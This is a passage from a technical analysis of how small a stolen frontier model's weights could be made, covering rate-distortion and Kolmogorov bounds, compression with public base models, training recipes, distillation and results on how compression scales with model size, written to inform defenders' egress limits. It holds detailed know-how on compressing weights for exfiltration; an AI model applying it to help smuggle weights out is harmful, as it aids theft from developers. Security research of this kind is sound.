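The most useful evidence would be plots of scores on demanding tasks against bits per weight, for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Researchers would compress the same model to several sizes, such as 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 bits per weight, calculated from the size of the whole file. They would test each copy immediately and again after different amounts of recovery training. The tests should include competition mathematics, long software projects, obscure facts and long documents, because easy multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage.

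Each graph should also show the score of the best free model after the same further training. The smallest file size worth stealing is the one at which the recovered copies' score falls to that model's score.

Published results cover only small parts of these curves. *ThinkBit* tested hard problems before and after additional training, but only near 2 bits and on models with at most 14 billion weights. Brown and colleagues used fewer bits but ran no hard reasoning tests. If a large model at 1 bit regained its original scores on hard tasks after retraining, tests run right after compression would greatly overstate the minimum size of a useful copy. If MMLU scores recovered but scores on hard tasks did not, the good result at around 1 bit would be due more to the choice of test than to retraining.

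## Whether the theorems bind one particular trained network

The four views also differ on whether a theorem about random sources limits the size of a single file. Rate-distortion theory gives an average over everything a source might produce, but a thief copies one model.

Gao and colleagues concede that a real network is compressed only once and does not come from such a source. They treat the weights as random because a different sample of training data, or different random choices during training, would have produced different weights.

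They also proved a result that needs no distribution. For a very simple network with given weights, under certain conditions, the copy with the smallest importance-weighted error also has the smallest output error. This theorem does apply to one particular network, but it only identifies the best copy within a given class, such as all copies with half the weights removed, and sets no minimum number of bits.

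### How a limit could apply to a single file

If a decoder had the finished network built into it, the compressed file would need no bits. A minimum file size for one network therefore makes sense only if the decoder counts as part of the file, or if someone chose the decoder without knowing the network.

Once the decoder is fixed, random data is very unlikely to compress much better than average. Fewer than 2^(n−k) files are shorter than n − k bits, so a decoder can reproduce fewer than one in 2^k of all n-bit strings from files that short. If coin flips produced the string, the chance of saving more than 100 bits is less than one in 10^30. Lossy coding is similar. For a billion independent Gaussian weights, the finite-block formula implies that a network that needed 0.001 bits per weight less than average would be about 30 standard deviations below the mean.

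If training drew the weights from the assumed distribution, the theorem would limit one network almost as firmly as it limits the average. But a Gaussian source needs more bits than any other source with the same variance, so the Gaussian formula gives a minimum only if the weights have no structure that a compressor could exploit.

Statistical tests can miss such structure completely. Before training starts, a program fills the network's matrices with Gaussian numbers that a pseudorandom generator calculates from one short number, the seed. A trillion of these weights would look Gaussian and independent in any ordinary test. By the formula, storing them with a root-mean-square error of 25% would take 2 bits per weight, or 250 GB. But the generator and the seed, a few kilobytes in total, reproduce every weight exactly.

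### The shape of the weight distribution

Trained weights look roughly Gaussian. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) found that weights closely resemble a Gaussian distribution across different models, layers and types of matrix, with averages within 0.00001 of zero. Lifar and colleagues assume independent Gaussian weights but call this "certainly not a precise model". They tested the resemblance in Llama-2-7B by comparing, for each matrix, the share of weights below each value with the share that the best-fitting Gaussian predicts. In the feed-forward layers and in two of the four types of attention matrix, the largest difference was under one percentage point in every layer.

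The other two types, the query and key matrices, determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. They had slightly heavier tails, and a Laplace distribution fitted the key matrix better in about half the layers. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, found roughly Gaussian weights in a wider range of models. Ding fitted a curve to the absolute values of the weights in each matrix, leaving out the largest and smallest tenth. Gaussian weights give this curve a shape parameter of about 1.20. In 12 models from seven families, the typical values for feed-forward matrices were between 1.186 and 1.204, while those for query and key matrices were further from 1.20. The method cannot detect unusually large weights, because it discards them. Ding also cites measurements on thirty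 networks that found heavier tails than a Gaussian has.

A compressor can gain little from these differences in shape. Even if every weight followed a Laplace distribution, the required rate would be at most 0.10 bits per weight below the Gaussian figure.

The seed probably doesn't help much after training either. EleutherAI released the starting weights of its Pythia models, so Ding could compare them with the finished ones. Training had moved the weights in the feed-forward matrices far from their starting values, although their distribution was still nearly Gaussian.

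Some structure appears only when the weights are sorted by their position in the network. In an early feed-forward layer of a Qwen model, Ding found unusually many very small weights and traced many of them to whole channels that training had suppressed. A weight a tenth of the usual size needs 3.3 fewer bits for the same absolute error, so a compressor that treats such channels separately can save space. Large weights can be unnecessary too. Lifar and colleagues found a few rows with abnormally large weights in two layers of Qwen3-8B, and setting those rows to zero raised perplexity by less than 0.01.

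### Dependence between weights

If weights depended on one another in simple ways, ordinary file compressors should be able to exploit those dependencies. Lifar and colleagues ran two such compressors, Zstandard and LZMA, on WaterSIC's 2-bit output for 14 matrices from Llama-3.2-1B.

| Method | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the integers in each matrix | 1.96–1.99 |
| Zstandard | 2.01–2.14 |
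| LZMA | 2.10–2.19 |

Both compressors can exploit repeated sequences as well as uneven frequencies, but their output was slightly larger than the simple entropy for every matrix. The tests found only a little structure, since a code with separate frequencies for each column would have saved 0.04 to 0.13 bits per weight, before counting the space for the frequencies themselves.

The small effect that Brown and colleagues got from training a model to have less correlated rows points the same way.

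A general-purpose compressor would miss other kinds of structure. Suppose a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is low-rank because it is the product of two Gaussian matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. Each of its 16.8 million weights is a sum of 64 products, so a histogram of the weights looks almost Gaussian, and there are no repeated sequences to find. But the two smaller matrices contain only 524,288 numbers, a thirty-second as many.

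To look for low-rank structure, researchers split a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each the product of one column and one row. The sizes of these parts are the matrix's singular values. According to work by Thamm and colleagues that Ding cites, most singular values of trained matrices follow roughly the same distribution as those of a random matrix, and the deviations are mainly among the largest and smallest. Trained matrices therefore look like a few structured parts added to something close to noise.

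Storing a few structured parts separately saves many bits only if they account for much of the variance of the weights. In a matrix of the same size, storing 40 of them at 4 bits per number takes about 0.08 bits per weight. If they account for half the variance, removing them halves the variance left to encode, which saves 0.5 bits per weight. If they account for a tenth, the saving is about 0.08 bits per weight, which only offsets the bits used to store them.

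The evidence suggests that the Gaussian formula is a decent estimate for individual matrices and that the structure found so far could save roughly a tenth of a bit per weight. That is a small saving for a file that uses 4 bits per weight, but it is as large as the entire file at 0.1 bits per weight. The tests examine one matrix at a time, so they would miss any pattern that several layers share.

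### What symmetries save

Different sets of weights can give exactly the same model. In a feed-forward layer, each hidden unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, and the layer adds up the contributions of all units. Reordering the units along with their weights therefore does not change the output.

A compressor can exploit this freedom by letting the order of the units carry part of the file. With 16,384 hidden units there are 16,384! possible orders, so the choice of order can carry

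log₂(16,384!) ≈ 206,000 bits

In a network of width 4,096 with three feed-forward matrices per layer, those units have about 201 million weights. The saving is 0.001 bits per weight. For h hidden units and width d it is roughly

(log₂ h − 1.44) / (3d) bits per weight

so it shrinks as networks get wider. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the units of each feed-forward layer can be reordered independently. The total saving therefore grows with the number of layers, but so does the number of weights. For a trillion weights at this rate, it would come to about 0.13 GB. Reordering attention heads adds even less, since 32 heads can carry only 118 bits.

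Rotations offer more freedom because they are continuous. A rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 free numbers, and if any rotation of the weights gives the same model, a compressor can store that many fewer numbers. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) presents a working method. The encoder takes some bits from the part of the file already written, uses them to choose a rotation, and stores the rotated weights. The decoder identifies the rotation by comparing the weights with a standard orientation, and so recovers the bits.

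The rotation method saved a further 3 to 5% of the original size on OPT and Llama-2 models that SliceGPT, a structured pruning method, had already reduced. At the 20% pruning setting, for example, pruning alone made Llama-2-7B 9.4% smaller than the original, and adding the rotation method made it 14.1% smaller, while perplexity rose slightly from 6.86 to 6.98.

An ordinary transformer can't get this saving because its skip connections add each block's input, unchanged, to the block's output, so separate blocks can't use separate rotations. SliceGPT makes separate rotations possible by adding two matrices to the skip connections of every block. By the formulas of He and colleagues, the rotation method saves about half as much space as these matrices take up.

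The weights inside an ordinary transformer's attention heads can still be changed continuously in some ways without changing the network's output. Each head multiplies by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, and any invertible change to the first can be undone in the second. In Llama-2-7B, this means 128² numbers can be chosen freely in each of the 32 heads, about 0.26% of the weights in a layer. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) concludes from such symmetries that large models often lie on lower-dimensional surfaces in the space of all possible weights. That may be right, but the exact symmetries of an ordinary transformer seem to reduce the number of dimensions by well under one per cent.

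Larger savings would have to come from redundancy that happens to exist in a particular network. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls exact cases of this "accidental symmetries". For example, if a hidden unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value, and if two units are identical, they can be merged into one. The paper's software does not search for these cases, because they depend on the values of the weights and not just on the network's design.

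*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) considers how to compress a whole set of interchangeable units, not just their order, while preserving the function they compute. The theory treats each unit as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so the example above has 16,384 points in 12,288 dimensions. Points in such a space are usually far apart, so it is doubtful that many units could be merged without changing the model.

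### Kolmogorov complexity and its lossy version

Another branch of information theory applies to single objects without using probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes K(s) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

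DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, describe an extension to lossy compression that Vereshchagin and Vitányi published in 2004. For an object x and a permitted distortion ε, the algorithmic rate-distortion function is

r(ε) = min K(y), over all y whose distortion from x is less than ε

If x is a trained network, r(ε) is the length of the shortest program that prints an acceptable copy of it, which is what a defender would like to know. The definition counts the decoder as part of the program, so hiding the network there doesn't reduce the length. It also covers any structure that a program can exploit.

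Compressing a network gives an upper bound on r(ε), because the compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the copy. A better compressor lowers the bound. The exact value cannot be determined, because some shorter programs run for a very long time and no general method can tell whether they will finish.

No general method can prove a large lower bound either. Suppose a reliable method could certify that particular files need more than a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible files in order and print the first one the method certifies. If the program, including the method, is a million bits long, the printed file has a description of only a million bits, and its certificate is false. A reliable method can therefore never certify a complexity much greater than its own length. The argument also covers lossy compression, because an exact copy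 always counts as an acceptable approximation.

At 1 bit per weight, a trillion-weight model takes 10^12 bits, far more than the length of any plausible method of proof. So even if a stolen copy needed that many bits, nobody could prove it from the weights alone. The counting argument about stored facts does apply to a single model, because it relies on the facts being random to the receiver and not on any property of the weights.

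DeMoss and colleagues used compression to estimate r(ε) for small networks learning modular arithmetic, with the change in training loss as the distortion. They removed as much detail from the weights as the distortion limit allowed, then compressed what was left. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler approaches, whose bits mostly encode noise left over from the random starting weights and from training.

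The estimated complexity rose while the networks memorised the training examples. In networks trained with suitable penalties, it later fell sharply as they learned the underlying rule. Networks trained without penalties never learned the rule, and their complexity stayed high. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore compress to very different sizes, so no formula based only on the number and variance of the weights can give the minimum size for both.

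The ratio of 30 to 40 is not a reliable estimate for large language models, because the networks were tiny and the best-performing training method made them easier to compress by adding noise to the weights and penalising complicated matrices. But the experiment shows that a network can contain much less information than its size suggests.

### The claim that 1.58 bits is the limit

Zhang argued in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (June 2026) that 1.58 bits per weight is the limiting precision for weight quantisation. The number is log₂ 3, the information in a choice among three values such as −1, 0 and 1. If this were also the minimum for compressed files, a trillion-weight model would take at least about 198 GB.

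Zhang's theorems instead concern which functions a network can approximate when each weight may take only a few values. With more than one bit per weight, a sufficiently deep network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. If every weight must be 0 or 1, there is a function that every such network approximates with an error of at least some fixed amount. That function has a single bump, which equals 1 when the first input is 0 and falls to 0 when that input is −1 or 1.

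For ordinary feed-forward networks, this result comes from the lack of negative weights, not the number of bits. With weights of 0 and 1 and the usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, raising an input can never lower the output. Such a network can't produce a bump, because a bump has to go up and come down again.

Zhang also says that the result holds for weights of −1 and 1, but this looks wrong for ordinary feed-forward networks. The function

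max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. A ReLU network can compute it with weights of −1 and 1, using two copies of the middle unit, if it can also add constants of −1, 0 and 1 inside the units. The proof assumes that a 1-bit network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, which isn't true if units can add constants.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would not set a minimum file size. Zhang allows the network to become as deep as necessary, so the total number of bits has no fixed relation to the number of weights in an original model. Three-valued weights can also take less than 1.58 bits each. If 98% are 0 and the rest are split evenly between −1 and 1, entropy coding reduces them to 0.16 bits per weight.

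Language models did become suddenly worse at 1 bit per weight in Zhang's experiments. But the experiments included no precision between 1 and 2 bits, so they can't show that the limit is at 1.58 bits. The sign-matrix methods described earlier also produce working, though damaged, models at about 1 bit per weight and below. The weights rebuilt by these methods can take many more than two values.

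## What the receiver already has in data, models and computing power

R(D) is a lower bound only for a receiver who has no side information. A real thief has public text, open-weight models and perhaps many GPUs. If the text or the models are correlated with the secret weights, information theory quantifies how many bits they can save.

### Coding for a receiver with side information

Let X be the source and Y the side information, and suppose that both the encoder and the decoder have Y. The smallest possible rate is then the conditional rate-distortion function:

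R(D | Y) = min I(X; X̂ | Y), over all reconstructions with average distortion at most D

This has the same form as R(D), except that I(X; X̂ | Y) counts only the information about X that Y doesn't already provide. Gastpar and Sula (2024), in *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*, give the result for Gaussian numbers under squared error. If X has variance σ² and its correlation with Y is ρ,

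R(D | Y) = ½ log₂(σ²(1 − ρ²)/D), or 0 if D exceeds σ²(1 − ρ²)

The best guess of X from Y has a mean squared error of σ²(1 − ρ²), so the file only has to describe that remainder. For a permitted error of 6.25% of the variance, the formula gives:

| Correlation with the receiver's copy | Bits per weight | File for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 250 GB |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 224 GB |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 100 GB |
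| 0.95 | 0.32 | 40 GB |
| 0.99 | 0 | none |

If the receiver's own guess at the weights has a correlation of 0.99 with the true weights, its mean squared error is only 2% of their variance, so no file is needed. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a fifth of a bit per weight.

Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv studied the harder case in which only the decoder has Y. Suppose someone wants to send a temperature of 23 degrees to a friend who already knows it to within 2 degrees, but the sender doesn't know the friend's estimate. The sender only needs to send the remainder after dividing by 5, which is 3. Of the five whole numbers within 2 degrees of the friend's estimate, only one has that remainder. The message takes about 2.3 bits, however wide the range of possible temperatures.

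For Gaussian sources, an encoder that doesn't know Y, the data the receiver already has, needs no more bits than one that does. *Wyner-Ziv Coding Based on Multidimensional Nested Lattices* (2011) expresses this limit as distortion. If X equals Y plus independent noise of variance σ_Z², the smallest error at R bits is σ_Z² × 2^(−2R). In principle, someone could therefore make a file just as small without knowing exactly what the receiver has. For other sources, an encoder that doesn't know Y can need more bits.

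### Why separately trained models seldom help

These savings require weights that closely match the secret ones. A free model of the same size and design is almost useless for a weight-by-weight comparison, because training starts from random weights and the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. The fifth unit in one network may do the same job as the 812th in another, or it may have no counterpart.

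Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of other models. For three models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the differences were small and centred on zero. For three models from the Mistral-7B family, which has almost the same architecture but separate origins, the differences were much larger and had little structure, and the bits of the stored weights differed about equally often at almost every position.

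Even training on the same data doesn't make the weights match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) trained two models with the same method on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, three statistical tests found no sign that the two sets of weights were related.

The order of the units alone would be a weak obstacle, since anyone can reorder them without changing what the model computes. But reordering helps only if the units are nearly the same. By the formula above, saving even one bit per weight requires a correlation of about 0.87.

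### Differences from a public model

If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, only the difference between their weights is secret. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changes the last mantissa bits and almost never the sign. They compared each model with its public base bit by bit and compressed the result losslessly, which made many models less than half their original size. Lossless compression without the base saves only about a third.

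Lossy compression can go further, but the Gaussian formula is misleading here. Suppose the difference accounts for 1% of the variance of the secret weights. The correlation with the public weights is then about 0.995, so the formula gives zero bits at a permitted error of 6.25% of that variance. The receiver would use the public model and gain nothing from the fine-tuning. To keep the fine-tuning, the error has to be small compared with the difference. If the difference consists of independent Gaussian numbers, keeping the error to 6.25% of its variance takes 2 bits per weight again, however small the difference is.

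The public model does allow better quality for the same number of bits. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) stored differences at 2 bits per weight, using one bit for the sign of each difference and the other for a low-rank correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, one with 128 columns and the other with 128 rows. On average over twelve tests on five models, the compressed versions lost about 6% of the score gains from fine-tuning.

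One of these models was a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. Its score on AIME 2024 fell 3.3 points, from 45.6% to 42.3%, while the public base scored 7.8%. *ThinkBit* compressed all the weights of Qwen3-8B to about 2 bits each, and the model's score on a similar set of AIME problems fell 24 points. The models and test settings differ, but having the public base evidently helps a lot.

One bit per weight was too little for these models. BitDelta, which stores only the sign of each weight's change and a scale factor for each matrix, lost 56% of the gain from fine-tuning, and the DeepSeek model's AIME score fell to 8.1%. BitDelta had worked well on earlier models that changed less during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different amounts of mathematical text and found that the average change in a weight rose from 0.0005 with 100,000 examples to 0.0021 with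 14 million. BitDelta's relative error is similar for large and small changes, but its absolute error grows with the size of the change and damages the model more. A good copy is therefore likely to need more bits when a company has added more training to a public model.

In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) improved on BitDelta by using a separate scale factor for each row or column. They also measured the size of the finished files.

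| Fine-tuned model | Public base | File size | Ratio to 16-bit original | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.98 GB | 5.2 | about 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 4.77 GB | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | 3.77 GB | 7.8 | 2.1 |

The files are well above 1 bit per weight because the method leaves some parts of the model uncompressed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back contain about 1.05 billion weights. At 16 bits each, these weights would take 2.1 GB, or 70% of the file. If the tables were also stored as 1-bit differences, the file would be about 1 GB.

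The quality of these copies is less certain. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov tested them on five multiple-choice benchmarks, and the compressed models scored slightly higher than the originals. Llama's average was 69.3% before compression and 70.2% after. These tests probably measure little of what fine-tuning had added.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can change far fewer weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of 16-bit (BF16) weights stayed exactly the same from one training step to the next. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, but a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. For a model with 7 billion weights, a lossless record of the changes in one step took 140 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full set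 of weights.

Small changes accumulate over a full run, though. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of the weights. By the formula for pruning masks, recording the positions and new 16-bit values of those weights would take 1.1 to 5.7 bits per weight, averaged over the whole model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that much of the sparsity comes from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed few weights when the examples resembled what the model already tended to write.

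If a company trains only an adapter for a public model, the secret part is small by design. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post, puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB. For an organisation that normally sends out 1 GB a day, 100 MB is 2.4 hours of traffic.

### Help from models with unrelated weights

A thief doesn't have to reproduce the secret weights if other weights work as well. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seeds. After an earlier divergence, the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Large models can therefore come to behave more alike even if their weights don't match.

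The random codebook from Shannon's proof shows how few bits might be enough. Suppose the sender and receiver share a procedure that produces an endless list of candidate models. Let p be the chance that a candidate is acceptable, for instance because it reaches the thief's capability threshold. The sender tests the candidates in order and sends the position of the first acceptable one. On average this takes about 1/p tries, so the position takes about

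log₂(1/p) bits

If one candidate model in a million is acceptable, the message identifying it takes about 20 bits. The chosen model only needs to resemble the secret one in ability.

The size of p depends on what the receiver already has. If the procedure fills a network with random numbers, hardly any candidate will produce a sensible sentence, and the position could take many gigabytes to write down. A procedure that trains networks on public text produces far better candidates, and one that continues training the best open-weight model starts with all of that model's abilities. Each doubling of p shortens the position by only one bit, so shortening it by a gigabyte requires p to rise by a factor of 2 to the power of 8 billion. Public models can raise p by that much because nearly all random settings of the weights are useless.

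Searching such a list soon becomes impractical as the message gets longer. A 40-bit message already means testing about a trillion candidates. But training can find a good candidate without testing them all.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did something close to this. They used reinforcement learning to improve the mathematics of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adjusting only 13 numbers, v₁ to v₁₃. The numbers change each weight matrix W to

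W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the public weights, and P₁ to P₁₃ are fixed random matrices. Anyone who has the public model and the same random matrices can reconstruct the improved model from the 13 numbers, which take 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

The 208 bits raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 208 bits gave two-thirds of the full improvement. Training 196 numbers gave 87%. The result for GSM8K alone is less clear, because the paper's text reports a rise from 76% to 91%, but a table gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%.

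The size of the message depends on how much of the desired ability the public model lacks. The 208 bits didn't have to encode all of mathematical reasoning, because the public model already had most of the ability, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards brought the GSM8K score to only 83%. For the heavily fine-tuned models in *D-QRELO*, even 1 bit per weight was not enough.

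Extra computation can also replace transmitted bits when a model answers a single question. The blog post on text compression describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and then asks the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions. The ten answers, one bit each, closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of that improvement came from its further work on the problem.

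### The training recipe as a description of the model

At the extreme, the file contains no weights, only instructions for training the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that a complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes per line, 50,000 lines would take 2 MB, a millionth of the size of a trillion-weight model at 16 bits. The random seed adds a few bytes.

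The training data would be much larger. At two bytes per token, the 7 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2-1.5B would take about 14 TB, compared with 3 GB for the model. The description is short only if the receiver already has the text or can collect it from brief instructions.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that repeats the training exactly is as good a description of the weights as any other of the same length. In practice, exact repetition is difficult. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating a training run from the same seed on different hardware and software produced models that behaved only slightly more like the original than models trained with different seeds did. This would matter little to a thief, because another model of equal ability would be just as useful.

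A thief can steal fewer bits by doing more computation. A 16-bit copy works immediately, a heavily compressed one may need recovery training, and a training recipe requires a full training run with all the original computation and data. The minimum file size can only be defined for a receiver whose data, models and computing power are specified, so a bound that ignores these resources doesn't limit a thief who has them. The counting argument still applies, but only to facts that the receiver can't obtain elsewhere.

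Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in a conversation, so companies can't rely on what they call a "size defense" to protect them. But a stolen insight is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it, whereas stolen weights can be used at once. File size therefore limits poorly equipped thieves more than well-equipped ones, who can use the insights instead of the weights.

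The amount of computation needed to make up for missing bits also changes over time. According to the RAND report, the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model's performance two years later would take an eighth of the original computation.

### Distillation from a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights or its recipe, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. An egress limit that lets customers use the model can't rule this out, because the answers have to leave the data centre to reach them.

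Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described such copying in a joint advisory in September 2026. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, this let the companies develop their models much faster and spend less on training.

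At two bytes per token, a billion tokens take 2 GB, or 0.016 bits for each weight of a trillion-weight model. This small amount of text can be valuable because the companies already have capable models, computing power and experienced staff. The number of tokens doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from the answers, and distillation can teach only what the questions bring out. The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another.

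## What ratio a defender should plan for

The models that companies most want to protect probably have a trillion weights or more, but most of the evidence on strong compression comes from much smaller ones. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a promising result at 1.15 bits per weight for a model with 1.5 billion weights. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* reports that recent open mixture-of-experts models have between about 750 billion and 2.8 trillion weights, which is 500 to 1,900 times as many. A defender therefore has to judge how compression changes with model size before choosing a ratio to plan for.

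### Model size and mixtures of experts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Your Own Thoughts*, compressed models of very different sizes in the same way. They rounded every weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes a nominal 1.58 bits per weight before scale factors. They fitted the scale factors on 4 million tokens of mathematics and programming problems with each model's own worked solutions. The first five models in the table are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token.

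| Model | MATH-500 | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 90.8% → 38.6% | 27.8% → 12.2% | 76.2% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 96.8% → 63.0% | 34.7% → 17.0% | 87.2% → 54.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 97.2% → 76.8% | 37.8% → 22.5% | 86.6% → 74.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96.8% → 85.2% | 44.1% → 28.8% | 87.2% → 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 96.6% → 87.6% | 44.3% → 30.2% | 88.4% → 85.7% |
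| Qwen3 mixture of experts, 30 billion | 97.6% → 76.8% | 41.1% → 23.6% | 86.6% → 60.4% |
| Qwen3 mixture of experts, 235 billion | 98.6% → 78.8% | 45.5% → 26.9% | 89.0% → 67.1% |

Larger dense models lost less performance when compressed. On Omni-MATH, the smallest kept 44% of its original score and the 70-billion-weight model kept 68%. But the mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights did worse after compression than the dense model with 32 billion on all three tests. Most frontier-scale open models are mixtures of experts, so the trend among dense models may overstate how well a thief could compress a frontier model.

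Part of the gap may come from a shortage of calibration text. In both mixture-of-experts models, the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so an average expert receives only about 250,000 of the 4 million tokens. When Wang and colleagues cut the total calibration text for a dense 4-billion-weight model to 256,000 tokens, its MATH-500 score fell from 58.4% to 20.9%. With 16 million tokens it rose to 66.2%, higher than the 8-billion-weight model had scored with 4 million. The choice of text mattered even more, as the 4-billion-weight model solved none of the MATH-500 problems when it was calibrated on ordinary web pages.

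Better methods can also make up for a lower bit rate. On one mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, two earlier methods at 2.5 bits per expert weight averaged 62.4% and 59.6% on six tests, against 80.9% for the original. *ProQuant* (2026) introduces a method that averaged 67.3% at 1.5 bits.

At milder compression, large mixtures of experts keep most of their performance. One method in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* removes half the weights in each expert and stores the rest in 4 bits each. Including positions and scale factors, this takes roughly 2.6 bits per original weight. A model with 30 billion weights kept 89% of its average score, one with 397 billion kept 94%, and Kimi-K2.5, with a trillion, kept 96%. These models differ in more than size, but the larger ones lost less, as in the dense results. *GSQ* also reports a smaller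 loss for a larger model. At 2.13 bits, a Llama model with 70 billion weights lost 3.4 points on common-sense tests, while one with 8 billion lost 5.2.

Compression to about 2 bits per weight does some damage even to a model with a trillion weights. *GSQ* reduced Kimi-K2.5's experts from 4.5 to 2.13 bits per weight, and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 89.3% to 76.6%, although its programming score rose. *GSQ* attributes the drop to calibration text that was mostly mathematics and code. A later test with more varied text showed a much smaller loss, but it used a different model, Kimi-K2.6, so the text may not be the only reason.

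Other results give less reason to think that larger models tolerate compression better. Zhang and colleagues trained models at 1 bit per weight from the start, and the gap between these and 16-bit models persisted as model size grew to 1.3 billion weights. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights at 2 to 8 bits per weight. Accuracy on trivia questions rose with the total number of bits in the model, so shrinking a file tended to lower accuracy even when the model was large.

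These results suggest that a trillion-weight model loses somewhat less at a given bit rate than the small models in most experiments, but how much less at 1 bit is unclear. According to *GSQ*, QMoE was the first method to compress a model of about that size to less than 1 bit per weight. In 2023 it reduced Google's SwitchTransformer-c2048, which has 1.6 trillion weights, to about 0.8 bits per weight. That model is much older than today's reasoning models, so the test can't show how well they would handle hard tasks at such a rate.

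### Training length

In 2024 it looked as if longer training might make models harder to compress. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and quantised them with GPTQ and other methods. They fitted the increase in log loss with the formula

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the bits per weight after quantisation, and C, a, b and γ are fitted constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains, so the same rounding error destroys more. Past a certain point, further training even made the quantised model worse.

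*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the Pythia models, where the damage grew as the number of training tokens to the power 0.53. Training on ten times as much text therefore multiplied the damage by 3.4.

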